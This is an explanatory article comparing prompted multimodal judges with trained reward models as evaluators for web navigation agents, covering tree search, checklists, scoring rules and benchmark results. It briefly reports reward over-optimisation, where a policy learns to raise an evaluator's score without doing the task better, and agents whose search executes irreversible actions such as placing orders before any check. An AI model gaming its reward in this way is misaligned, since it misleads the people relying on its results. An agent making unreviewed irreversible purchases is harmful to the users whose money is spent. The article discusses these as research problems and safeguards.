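# Trained reward models and prompted multimodal models as evaluators for web navigation agents

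## Web agents, their evaluators and the argument for training them

A web agent is a program that operates a web browser for a person. Given an instruction in ordinary language, such as "When was the last time I bought shampoo", a language model works through the site one action at a time until it has an answer. Web agents often make mistakes, so their builders tend to add an evaluator, a model that scores the agent's actions either step by step or once it has finished. Some builders write instructions for a general model such as GPT-4o and use it as the evaluator without training it further. Others train a model, usually a small one, on examples of good and bad browsing. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) made the most direct case for training in *Web-Shepherd*, arguing that general models are too expensive, slow and unreliable for the work.

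### How a web agent works

The shampoo question is one of the tasks that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote for a mock online shop in *WebArena*. The agent starts on the shop's front page. A model called the policy proposes the agent's actions. It receives the instruction and the page and outputs a single action, such as a click on the account link. The browser carries out the click and loads the next page. The policy then receives that page and a record of the actions so far. The agent opens the purchase history, then an order, finds no shampoo in it, goes back and opens an older one. Eventually it outputs a date and stops. The sequence of pages and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

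A policy can read a page in two main forms. An accessibility tree lists the page's elements as text, giving each one's role (link, button, text box), wording and ID number. To press an "Add to Cart" button numbered 1582, the policy outputs a click on 1582. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it, and agent builders often draw numbered boxes around everything clickable so that the policy can again answer with a number. Either form can contain a lot of information. The real web pages recorded for *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) have 1,135 elements on average.

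Even so, the policy sees only part of the site. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) models this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard way to describe acting on incomplete information. At each step the site is in some state *s*, which covers everything about it, including the contents of its database. The browser displays only the visible part, the observation *o*. The policy picks an action *a*, and the site's code determines the new state, *T*(*s*, *a*). The agent receives a reward of 1 at the final step if it has met the goal, and 0 otherwise. In the shampoo task, the state includes the contents of every past order, while the page may show little more than a list of dates and totals.

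An evaluator that works from the same pages as the agent also cannot see the website's full state. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) score an attempt from its pages because the full state may include private database entries that the agent cannot read.

Long tasks are harder to complete because the agent must get every step right. The tasks in Mind2Web take 7.3 actions on average, and on one part of the test a fine-tuned 2023 model got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of whole tasks. If a policy gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.52 and *n* = 7.3, this gives 0.8%. The model's actual rate is higher, presumably because correct steps cluster in short and easy tasks, but it is still only a tenth of the step score. By the same formula, a policy must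 get about 91% of steps right to finish half of its seven-step tasks.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because an agent that clicks the wrong button can often press the back button, as *AgentPRM* (2025) points out. But it also ignores how errors spread on a live site, where a bad action leads to a page that makes the next choice harder. In one of the tree-search paper's examples, an agent has to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. It adds one, returns to the home page and never reaches the other. Some actions, such as placing an order, are also hard to undo.

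### The test sets

Experiments on evaluators repeatedly use four test sets. One of them, WebArena, has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a software-development site and a store-management system, and also provides a map and some reference works. Zhou and colleagues wrote a check for each task that tests the result, regardless of how the agent reached it. For example, if the task is to ask on the forum whether you need a car in New York, a program fetches the newest post and checks that it is in the New York section and contains the right words. Computer science students completed 78% of a sample of the tasks, while the best GPT-4 agent of 2023 completed 14% of the full set.

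WebArena-Lite is a subset of 165 WebArena tasks. In *VisualAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dropped the tasks that span several sites and repaired 30 of the remaining ones by hand, nearly a fifth of the subset, because of problems such as a wrong stored answer or overly strict matching. So when an evaluator disagrees with an official WebArena score, the official score may be wrong.

VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on three sites (classified ads, a shop and a forum), and every task requires looking at pictures. A typical task is "Add something like what the man is wearing to my wish list." Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks recorded on 137 real sites. The model under test sees a page from a human demonstration and predicts what the person did next. Its prediction doesn't affect which page comes up, and a sensible alternative route counts as an error.

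Agents have improved a lot since these sets appeared. On *WebArena-Pro*, a set of 300 new tasks from Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), the best agents complete 62.3%. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as policies in their task-completion experiments, and both failed most of the time. An evaluator that helps policies like these may help stronger ones less.

### Prompted judges and trained reward models

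Tasks outside a test set have no ready-made check, and the checks in a test set usually don't measure whether a given click was a good idea. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with programming, where a compiler or a unit test can often verify an intermediate step. The value of a click depends on the task, on what changed on the screen and on what the agent does afterwards. No automatic test covers that, so a model has to judge it.

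A prompted judge is a general language or multimodal model (one that reads images as well as text) that evaluates by following written instructions, without being trained for the task. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4V the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots, and asked whether the agent had succeeded. GPT-4V's verdicts agreed with human ones 85.3% of the time. A trained reward model has learned from labelled examples to judge steps or attempts at web tasks. Kim and colleagues trained one, Web-Shepherd, on about 40,000 comparisons between a good action and a rejected one, plus a checklist for each task, which is a short list of subgoals used to track progress.

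An evaluator can combine trained and prompted parts. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model on 1,263 screenshots with descriptions to turn pages into text. They then prompted an ordinary language model to decide from that text whether the agent had succeeded. Because the language model was not trained to judge, the system is a prompted judge by the definition above.

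The difference between prompting and training is easily confused with three other differences, and much of the argument depends on distinguishing them.

Whether a judge is trained or prompted doesn't determine its size, although the usual picture is of a huge prompted judge and a small trained one. Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, as a prompted judge. Kerboua and colleagues prompt Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, to mark attempts on WebArena-Pro. Web-Shepherd comes with 3 or 8 billion parameters, but its developers call the method "model-agnostic" and nothing in it rules out a large base model. So if a small trained judge costs less than a large prompted one, the saving may come entirely from its size.

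Evaluators also differ in what they look at. A process reward model scores single steps of an unfinished attempt, and an outcome reward model scores a finished attempt as success or failure. People use both names for prompted models too, although the names suggest training (Kim and colleagues write of "prompt-based PRMs"), and there are trained and prompted evaluators of each kind. Web-Shepherd is trained and scores steps. The GPT-4o judge in the tree-search paper is prompted and also scores unfinished attempts. He and colleagues prompted GPT-4V to mark finished ones, and *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to do the same. Kim and colleagues argue for scoring steps because an agent cannot, for example, book a non-refundable plane ticket eight times and keep the best booking. That seems right, but it is an argument for judging an action before the agent takes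 it, which a prompted judge can also do.

Evaluators also differ in whether they write out their reasoning or just give a score. Web-Shepherd writes feedback before its verdict. The judge in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) is also trained, but it picks directly between two candidate actions, using a prediction of the resulting pages and no written reasoning. It did better than Web-Shepherd on a shared test. Prompted judges vary in the same way. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4V reason first, whereas VisualWebArena uses a language model to mark some free-form answers with only "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", so a prompted judge is part of the official score for those tasks. A judge that writes a paragraph before each verdict will be slower than one that outputs a single word, whether it is trained or prompted.

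### Where evaluators come in

The simplest use of an evaluator is to rank actions. The policy proposes several actions, the evaluator scores each before any takes effect, and the browser executes the best one. *WebOperator* (2025) does this with a score between 0 and 1, computed from the instruction and the pages and actions so far. In tree search, the agent instead tries several actions from a page, scores the pages they lead to, and returns to the most promising one.

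Evaluators can also be applied to finished attempts. Pan and colleagues had an evaluator mark each attempt, and when it marked one as a failure, the agent reflected on what had gone wrong and tried again. This raised the success rate of a GPT-4 agent on WebArena by up to 29% in relative terms. They also used an evaluator to filter training data for an agent that operates iPhone apps, and training only on the approved behaviour gave a relative gain of around 75%.

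Precision, the share of attempts judged successful that really were, matters most when an evaluator is used for filtering. Recall, the share of real successes that the evaluator recognises, matters less because low recall only discards some good attempts. Precision depends considerably on the underlying model, and larger or better-known models are not always more precise. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested one judging method with three models and reported precision of 73.7% with GPT-4o, 75.7% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 82.0% with o4-mini.

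In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to raise the evaluator's score. The OpenWebRL team used GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, and an attempt earned a positive reward only if it followed the required format and GPT-4.1 judged it a success. To save money, they then trained their 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts labelled by GPT-4.1. A flawed evaluator does the most harm in reinforcement learning because the policy can learn to raise the score without getting better at the task, a problem called reward over-optimisation.

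These uses require very different numbers of judgements. For a ten-step task, marking the finished attempt takes one judgement, while ranking five candidate actions at every step takes 50. The search in the tree-search paper can examine up to 20 pages for each action the agent commits to, so it could take 200. For a set of ten-step tasks the size of WebArena, the totals would be 812, 40,600 and up to 162,400 judgements.

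### The argument for training

The case for trained reward models comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Web agents need very many judgements.
2. At that volume, prompted judges cost too much and take too long.
3. Prompted judges are also unreliable.
4. Training a model for the job repairs both faults.

Kim and colleagues argue that speed, cost and performance make trained reward models "absolutely necessary" for web agents. On cost, they estimate that a tree search over WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-4o alone would come to about $14,000. To compare performance, they built a test in which the evaluator sees five candidate actions at each step, one of them correct. Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the evaluator ranks the correct action first, and trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which it does so at every step. On the WebArena part of the test, their 8-billion-parameter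 model reached a trajectory accuracy of 85.0%, compared with 5.0% for a prompted GPT-4o-mini.

One premise can be false without the other. The first is true of search and action ranking but mostly false of grading finished attempts, and where it is false, the second tends to be false too. In WebArena-Pro, judging 300 attempts with the prompted Qwen model cost less than $4, while running the stronger agents cost between $166 and $689. Programmed checks settle some of the criteria first, so the model doesn't have to judge them all. The second premise also depends on which model is prompted and its price at the time.

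The third premise depends on what is being judged. A model that agrees with people about finished attempts 85% of the time may still be poor at telling a useful click from a useless one, and a newer model may be good at both. The fourth premise combines lower cost with higher accuracy, but a trained judge can have one without the other. OpenWebRL's small judge is cheaper than GPT-4.1, but it was trained on GPT-4.1's labels, so there is little reason to expect it to be more accurate. A trained judge may also do well on the kinds of site it was trained on and badly on others.

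Even if all four premises hold, training an evaluator is necessary only if nothing else would fix the faults. Other possible fixes include using a cheaper prompted model, adding a checklist to the prompt, or consulting the judge less often. Koh and colleagues, who used a prompted judge for their tree search, made a weaker claim in 2024. They called training a custom evaluator a promising direction for future work and said it might outperform their prompted judge.

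## Prompted models as evaluators in tree search

Koh and colleagues were the first to make tree search work on realistic web tasks, using GPT-4o as a prompted judge to guide the search. Later work on web agents often adopts their scoring scheme or argues against it, so its details matter to the case for training evaluators.

### The search algorithm

The method is a best-first search, loosely related to the A* algorithm for finding routes through a graph. The program keeps a queue of unexamined pages, called the frontier, and always examines the one with the highest score next. It looks at most five actions ahead (the depth), tries five actions from each page (the branching factor) and examines at most 20 pages before the agent has to move (the budget).

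Starting from the agent's current page, the program repeats four steps:

1. Take the highest-scoring page off the frontier and bring the browser to it.
2. Ask the judge to score the page between 0 and 1. If this is the best score so far, record the page as the best one.
3. Stop if the score is high enough to suggest that the agent has met the goal, or if the budget has run out.
4. Otherwise, unless the page is already at the maximum depth, have the policy propose five actions, carry out each one, and add the resulting pages to the frontier.

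When the search stops, the agent moves to the best page, which may be several actions away, and starts a new search from there. To propose actions, the program samples 20 outputs from the policy and keeps the five most frequent. Koh and colleagues ended every attempt after five actions to save computing, which made some of the longer tasks impossible to complete. The searching agent still completed 26.4% of VisualWebArena, compared with 19.8% for the same agent without search and with up to 30 actions.

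As a result of step 4, each of the five new pages joins the frontier with the score of the page it came from. The judge scores a new page only when the program returns to it. This saves a lot of moving back and forth between pages, but sibling pages start with equal scores, so the scores can't be used to choose between them until the program has visited them.

Returning to an earlier page is also difficult, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text typed into a form. The program instead resets the whole site to its starting state and replays the recorded actions that led to that page. This is possible in WebArena and VisualWebArena because researchers run their own copies of the sites, but they can't reset a real online shop.

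### From a prompt to a score

The judge's prompt is adapted from the one Pan and colleagues had used on finished attempts. GPT-4o receives the instruction, the most recent screenshots, the actions so far, the page's address and any answer the agent has given. The conditions for success depend on the task. If the user wants information, the agent must have output the answer. If the user wants a particular page, the last screenshot must show it. If the user wants something changed, the agent must have saved the change, so a review it typed but never posted counts as a failure.

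GPT-4o writes out its reasoning, then "success" or "failure", and then whether the agent is on the right track. A success counts as 1, a failure on the right track as 0.5, and any other failure or an unreadable answer as 0. The program asks the same question 20 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and takes the average:

*v* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₂₀) / 20, where each *x* is 0, 0.5 or 1.

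In one WebArena task on the store-management site, the search used up its budget without finding a page that scored 1. The best page scored 0.68, the agent went there, and the attempt succeeded. Twenty such answers can only average to a multiple of 0.025, so 0.68 must be a rounded 0.675, from a total of 13.5. Eight successes, eleven "on the right track" answers and one failure would produce it:

(8 × 1 + 11 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 20 = 0.675.

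Thirteen successes, one "on the right track" and six failures would give the same result. The search treats these cases alike, although in the second the model's judgments are split between the agent having finished and the agent being lost.

Asking the question several times and averaging the answers reduces both ties between pages and random error. A single answer allows only three scores, while five allow 11 and twenty allow 41. With the first split above, single answers have a standard deviation of 0.29. If the answers are independent, the standard error is 0.13 for an average of five and 0.06 for an average of twenty. Suppose two pages have that spread and their long-run averages differ by 0.1. By the normal approximation, the judge would rank the worse page higher about 29% of the time with five samples and 13% with twenty. More samples don't help if GPT-4o misreads a page in the same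 way every time.

### What the judge contributed

Koh and colleagues tested how much the judge mattered by trying different judges on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, with GPT-4o as the policy throughout. One replacement was LLaVA, an open-weight multimodal model with 34 billion parameters, which could take only the current screenshot as input. Another was the test set's own success check, which gives the true reward. The last column of the table below shows each judge's improvement over no search as a share of the improvement with the true reward.

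| Evaluator | Success rate | Share of the true reward's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, 1 sample | 28.5% | 21% |
| LLaVA, 20 samples | 30.0% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, 5 samples | 32.5% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, 20 samples | 37.0% | 66% |
| True reward | 43.5% | 100% |

A prompted judge clearly helped, but it needed repeated sampling. With no additional training, GPT-4o helped the agent complete 25 more of the 200 tasks, about two thirds of the gain when the search knew for certain whether it had succeeded. With one sample the gain was eight tasks, which could partly be luck, since the standard error on a success rate over 200 tasks is about three percentage points. At 20 samples a page, a search that uses its whole budget needs 400 answers from the judge. If each search moves the agent only one action forward, a five-action attempt needs 2,000 answers, each of which costs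 money.

A trained reward model could plausibly replace all 20 samples if it produced a steady score in one pass. Koh and colleagues raised the idea of training a value model after reporting these results. Search with their best judge scored 6.5 points lower than search with the true reward, but the room for improvement may be larger than that. The true reward gives no credit for partial progress, so it doesn't help the search choose between two unfinished attempts. A judge that reliably recognised both success and partial progress might do better than the 43.5% achieved with the true reward.

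However, the results suggest that smaller models can also be useful judges. LLaVA with 20 samples did about as well as GPT-4o with one. On the full VisualWebArena set, the success rate of an agent with Llama-3-70B as its policy rose from 7.6% to 13.5% with LLaVA as the judge, and to 16.7% with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o-mini served as both policy and judge, search raised the success rate from 9.1% to 14.4%, so a judge need not be stronger than the policy to help it. The gains were smaller on WebArena, where the GPT-4o agent went from 15.0% to 19.2%. Koh and colleagues suspect this is because their judge relies heavily on screenshots, and suggest that adding the accessibility tree might help.

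Other methods also aim to make a prompted judge's scores more stable. *ExACT* (2024) had models debate the value of a page during a search on VisualWebArena, which added 1.6 points on average. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) argues that scoring pages separately is a mistake, because a model that rates one page at a time uses the scale inconsistently, and small changes to the prompt can shift its scores unpredictably. Its judge sees all the sibling pages together and scores them between −1 and 1 in a single answer, so it can compare them.

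Their agent completes about 77% of OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. This result can't be attributed to the comparison alone, because the system also learns from failed branches and removes duplicate actions. Still, the agent is recent and very capable, it relies on a prompted judge, and it addresses the noise by changing the question put to that judge.

### Judging finished attempts at run time

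A simpler alternative to tree search is to let the agent finish several attempts and keep the best. Kim and colleagues rule this out for web navigation because of cases like the plane ticket, and conclude that outcome reward models cannot be part of any run-time algorithm in this setting.

Koh and colleagues compared two uses of their GPT-4o judge on the same 200 tasks. Using it to pick the best of several finished attempts raised success from 24.5% to about 30%, with gains levelling off at around seven attempts. Tree search, which used the judge along the way, did better for a similar amount of computing, reaching 32.0% with a budget of five pages.

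The levelling off may be due more to scoring attempts separately than to judging finished attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, turned each attempt into a short account of what every action had changed, then prompted a model to compare all the accounts and pick one. With ten attempts by a GPT-5 agent, success on OSWorld rose from 62.6% to 69.9%. They also tested a judge that scored each attempt separately from 1 to 5. A GPT-5 Mini agent succeeded 49.8% of the time with a single attempt. With ten attempts, separate scoring raised this to 50.4% and comparison raised it to 60.2%.

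More attempts can lower the success rate when the judge is weak, because each additional failure is another chance for it to give a failed attempt a high score. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) simulated the choice among up to ten stored attempts at general agent tasks, not specifically web tasks. With one judge, the success rate peaked at five attempts and then declined. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it ended slightly below the success rate of a single attempt. With the best judge, it rose by 22.6 points.

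*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents sometimes produce a correct attempt but fail to select it. In one OSWorld experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, at least one of four attempts succeeded on 79.1% of tasks, but the chosen attempt succeeded on only 71.6%.

An agent can also use the verdict to decide whether to try again, which Pan and colleagues allowed for up to three rounds. Their 29% relative gain came with GPT-4V as the judge, while a cheaper judge made from open-weight models gave 16%. Rejecting a successful attempt did more harm than approving a failed one, which only lost the agent its chance to retry. After a wrong rejection, the agent had to start again and nearly always failed the second time. In a real shop this would be worse still, because the agent might place the same order twice.

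All of these experiments ran on sites or machines that the researchers could restore, a condition Kim and colleagues do not mention. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues say that their method needs every attempt to begin from the same state. Running each attempt on its own virtual machine usually achieves this, but attempts can still interfere with each other through anything they share online, such as an email account or a shopping cart.

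Many web tasks, however, contain no action that is hard to undo, and in others the agent can stop before reaching one. An agent can look up the date of a shampoo order eight times without harm. It could also search for a flight eight times, stopping before payment each time, and buy one ticket after a judge picks the best itinerary. Tree search can also work on live websites. *Agent Q* (2024) tested an agent on restaurant bookings at OpenTable, with GPT-4V scoring finished attempts, and adding tree search raised its success rate from 81.7% to 95.4%. Diners can usually cancel a reservation for free, so a mistaken booking is much easier to undo than a plane ticket purchase.

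### Judging a page and judging an action

Irreversible actions, such as buying the plane ticket, are a problem for tree search as well as for repeated attempts. In step 4 of the algorithm, the browser carries out all five proposed actions so that the judge can look at the results. If one of them is a click on "Place order", the search makes the purchase before the judge evaluates it. Scoring each step doesn't prevent this if the score comes after the click. On a live site, the program could not reset the shop afterwards, and replaying the path to a later page would place the order again.

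Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and propose either a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive or fixed rules about which pages to avoid. They expect such a safeguard to be easier to add to tree search than to methods that run whole attempts, and suggest building it into the value function. In their algorithm, though, the value function evaluates a page only after the action has run, so the check would have to come earlier.

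*WebOperator* uses GPT-4o, prompted with a checklist, to score each action before the browser executes it. A simple rule also marks most button clicks and Enter key presses as possibly destructive, and the search postpones them. The rule is cautious, and only about 37% of the actions it marked turned out to be destructive. After executing an action, the program inspects the network traffic. A request that only fetches data is usually harmless, but one that sends or deletes data usually means that something on the site has changed. In that case the program discards every earlier page and starts a new tree from the current one.

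The experiments in *WebOperator* also suggest that search doesn't always help a better agent. On 155 WebArena-Lite tasks, adding plain tree search to an agent that already considered several actions at each step lowered its success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%, a difference of only five tasks. The full system reached 60.0%. The biggest improvement after the drop came from a new rule that chooses the next action based on the type of action and the progress so far, as well as the judge's score.

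Judging a page and judging an action are different jobs. For an instruction *I*, the judge in the original tree search computes

*v* = *f*(*I*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ),

where *o*ₜ is the page the agent has reached. A judge used for action ranking computes

*v* = *f*(*I*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is an action that nobody has carried out, so the page it leads to doesn't exist yet. Action ranking avoids the irreversibility problem because only the winning action ever runs. (The winner may of course still be a bad purchase.) In exchange, the judge has to foresee what each action will do, with nothing but the current page and the wording of a button to go on.

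Kim and colleagues name the prompted judge in the original tree search as an example of what they want to replace, but their test covers only actions that the agent has not yet taken. Low scores on that test suggest that prompted models are bad at predicting which action is right, but don't show that they are bad at recognising a promising page once the agent is on it. The tree-search results suggest that GPT-4o does this fairly well when it gets enough samples.

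A middle way is to have the judge score an imagined page. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a system called WebDreamer. In one example, the agent could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. For each option, GPT-4o writes a short description of what would change on the page. A prompted GPT-4o then scores the imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages the scores over several imagined outcomes. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, and the browser carries out only that click.

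On 233 VisualWebArena tasks, an agent without planning completed 17.6%, WebDreamer 23.6% and tree search 26.2%. WebDreamer achieved about 70% of tree search's improvement over the plain agent with barely more real actions than that agent, while tree search took two to three times as many. The imagined pages seem to matter, because most of WebDreamer's improvement disappeared when Gu and colleagues removed them and had the judge score the actions directly.

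WebDreamer also works on live websites, where tree search can't. On 100 live-website tasks from Online-Mind2Web, it raised the success rate from 26.0% to 37.0%.

Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict how pages change, but still used a prompted GPT-4o as the judge. WebDreamer completed 21.9% of the VisualWebArena tasks with the trained model, up from 17.2% with the same model before training. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* uses a trained judge instead.

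However, imagined pages quickly become unreliable. WebDreamer did best when it looked one action ahead. When it looked two or three ahead, the model began proposing actions that would not have been available on the imagined page, and every option looked reasonable. The original tree search, which used real pages, did better when it looked further ahead. Its success rate on the 200-task subset was 32.0% when it looked one action ahead and 37.0% when it looked up to five ahead.

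## How a web reward model is trained

A trained reward model learns from steps where someone has already recorded a good action. Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd, released in May 2025, to score one action at a time against a checklist. In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset but trained their model to compare two actions and pick the better one. Both teams also ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a system to see how much it matters.

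### Collecting good and bad actions

Kim and colleagues started with the sites in Mind2Web and dropped those that block automated browsers, which left 50. They gave annotators three hours of training and asked them to write five easy, ten medium and five hard tasks for each site. The annotators then carried out the tasks in a tool that recorded every page and action. Project managers reviewed the recordings and threw out 15%, leaving 851 tasks. The median easy task took about five steps and the median hard task about 20.

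These recordings contain 9,473 human actions, which became the good examples. Most agents write a short thought before each action, but the annotators had not, so a prompted model (Qwen-2.5-VL-72B) later wrote one for each human action.

Kim and colleagues collected the bad examples by sampling actions from several policies at each recorded step, including GPT-4o-mini and a small model fine-tuned on the human recordings. They kept up to five actions that differed from the human's. This produced 30,960 rejected actions, or about 3.3 for each human one. The collection's advertised size of 40,000 pairs seems to be the sum of the human and rejected actions (9,473 + 30,960 = 40,433), and the actual number of pairs is closer to 31,000. Because the rejected actions were sampled from policies, they are mistakes that agents really make.

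However, an action that differs from the human's isn't always a mistake. Suppose the person clicked on a search box before typing, while the policy proposed typing "Sony Camera" into the box straight away. Both work. To remove such cases, Kim and colleagues wrote rules that depend on what the human did:

- If the human scrolled or went to a new address, any other type of action counts as wrong.
- If the human clicked on something, clicking on an unrelated element counts as wrong.
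- If one action clicks on a box and the other types into the same box, the pair is dropped.
- If the human sent an answer to the user, GPT-4o checks whether the proposed action is wrong.

Kim and colleagues admit that the rules can't catch everything, and the rules seem to miss a lot. In *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 100 random pairs from WebArbiter's training data, which comes from this collection. In 30 of them, the rejected action was a valid alternative. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%.

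These errors are worse for a model that scores actions separately. If both actions are fine, a model that compares them and learns to prefer the human's still chooses a good action, although it has to make up a reason. A model that scores one action at a time learns to give a good action a low score, and may later do so even when the alternatives are worse.

### Checklists and written verdicts

Web-Shepherd has two jobs. It first turns the user's instruction into a checklist, and then marks the checklist for each proposed action.

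GPT-4o wrote the training checklists. Given the instruction and the full human recording, it wrote an analysis of the task and then listed the subgoals. Kim and colleagues wanted broad subgoals, so applying two separate filters would count as one "filtering" item. This lets the reward model accept different routes to the same result. Since 851 checklists were too few, GPT-4o also wrote them for about 1,000 Mind2Web instructions, then for further instructions it made up. The final set has about 3,600.

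To learn the second job, the model receives the checklist *C*, the page *o* and the proposed action *a*, along with the instruction and the history. Its target is a piece of text *y*, which consists of a paragraph of feedback followed by a verdict on every checklist item: "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The training loss is

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *C*, *o*, *a*).

The reward model is trained with the ordinary language-model loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the next word of the target text. The model writes its feedback before its verdicts, so it can use that reasoning to reach them. Versions of the 3-billion-parameter model trained without the checklist, or without the feedback, did substantially worse.

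Allowing "In Progress" as a verdict alongside "Yes" and "No" also helps. When Kim and colleagues tested this with a prompted GPT-4o-mini using checklists, its trajectory accuracy rose from 5.2% to 11.3%.

Kim and colleagues trained their reward model with LoRA, a method that keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Training took only about 16 GPU-hours, and most of the effort went into the data.

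### From verdicts to a score

To choose between actions, the agent needs a number. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so when Web-Shepherd reaches a verdict, a program can look up how likely each of the three answers was. It counts words such as "Done" and "Completed" as "Yes". For a checklist with *L* items, the score is

*r*(*o*, *a*) = (1/*L*) Σ [*P*(Yes) + 0.5 × *P*(In Progress)],

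where the sum runs over the items.

Take the shampoo question again, and suppose the agent has already opened its list of past orders. Action A opens the most recent order. Action B types "shampoo" into the shop's search box, which finds products for sale rather than past purchases. With made-up probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Checklist item | A: Yes | A: In Progress | A: score | B: Yes | B: In Progress | B: score |
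|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the order history | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Look for orders with shampoo | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Find the date of the latest one | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Tell the user the date | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Mean | | | 0.41 | | | 0.33 |

Action A gets the higher score. If the program had used only the most likely word for each item, both actions would have received "Yes", "In Progress", "No" and "No", and both would have scored 0.375. The probabilities also reflect the model's much lower confidence in its answers for B.

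Kim and colleagues tested how much this matters. The table gives trajectory accuracy on their own test, averaged over its four parts.

| How the program scores the verdicts | 3-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, words only | 12.2% | 14.8% |
| One answer, probabilities | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| Five answers, words averaged | 29.5% | 51.6% |
| Five answers, probabilities averaged | 51.4% | 63.7% |

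Scoring with probabilities instead of words more than tripled trajectory accuracy when the larger model gave a single answer. Step accuracy rose less, from 67.4% to 79.2%, but small gains at each step add up over a whole task. Ties probably explain part of the difference, because a four-item checklist scored by words has only nine possible totals and the program has to rank five actions.

The gain from using probabilities comes from the scoring rule rather than the training, so the same rule would work with any model whose word probabilities are available, including a prompted one. Web-Shepherd's published test results match the last row of the table, so they rely on five written answers per action. A steady score from a single pass is possible and might replace Koh and colleagues' 20 samples, but Web-Shepherd's trajectory accuracy drops by about 15 points when it is limited to one answer.

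The score also measures progress on the whole task, and only indirectly the value of the latest action. In the example, the first item adds almost the same amount to both scores because the agent had already finished it. An action that prepares for progress without completing anything may add very little to the score.

Kim and colleagues found that the reward model's three most common errors were misjudging what an action would lead to, misreading the current page, and making up checklist items. In one case of misjudging an action, the agent needed to scroll down to find a save button, but the model gave scrolling a low score and the agent clicked on something else. When the model misread the page, it often ignored what earlier actions had done, so the agent repeated itself. The made-up checklist items included using a filter or opening a customer reviews section that the site didn't have.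 The agent can never complete such an item, but it may earn credit for trying.

Checklist errors can lower accuracy. The results above use reference checklists, but an agent working on a new task has to generate its own. When the 8-billion-parameter model generated its own checklists, its trajectory accuracy fell from an average of 56.7% to 44.1% on the three Mind2Web parts of the test, and from 85.0% to 80.0% on the WebArena part.

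Kim and colleagues also varied the number of bad examples. They trained one version with a single rejected action for each good one and another with four, then had each version choose actions for a GPT-4o-mini agent on WebArena-Lite. The agent completed 41 of the 165 tasks with the first and 53 with the second, compared with 39 when it had no judge. So training on one rejected action per step produced a nearly useless judge. But the second version presumably saw more examples overall, so the ratio may not be what helped. (The paper labels both versions as the 8-billion model, but the second one's results are identical to those of the 3-billion model elsewhere in the paper, so the label is probably wrong.)

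### Models that output only a number

Web-Shepherd's way of learning, by writing text, is fairly new for reward models. The more traditional way is to have the model output a single number *R* and train it with a Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of action *a* being better than action *b* is

*P*(*a* beats *b*) = *e*^*R*(*a*) / (*e*^*R*(*a*) + *e*^*R*(*b*)).

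The loss is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gives that the action people preferred is the better one. If the preferred action scores 2 and the other scores 1, *P* is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, *P* is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so training doesn't give a score of 2 a fixed meaning.

Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on the same data. It did worse than Web-Shepherd, especially on the WebArena part of the test, which uses sites unlike those in the training data. They concluded that the Bradley-Terry model made poor use of the checklist. They may be right, but a model of this kind normally gives its score without writing feedback first, and removing the feedback hurt Web-Shepherd too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the loss.

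Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, built a more elaborate model of this type two months before Web-Shepherd. Their model, called Similar, covers phones and desktop computers as well as websites, and works from screenshots. It scores each step on five qualities:

- **Helpfulness:** how much the step contributes to completing the task.
- **Odds of success:** the share of simulated continuations from this step that end correctly.
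- **Efficiency:** how much the step shortens the remaining work.
- **Task relevance:** whether the step relates to the instruction.
- **Coherence:** whether it follows sensibly from the previous step.

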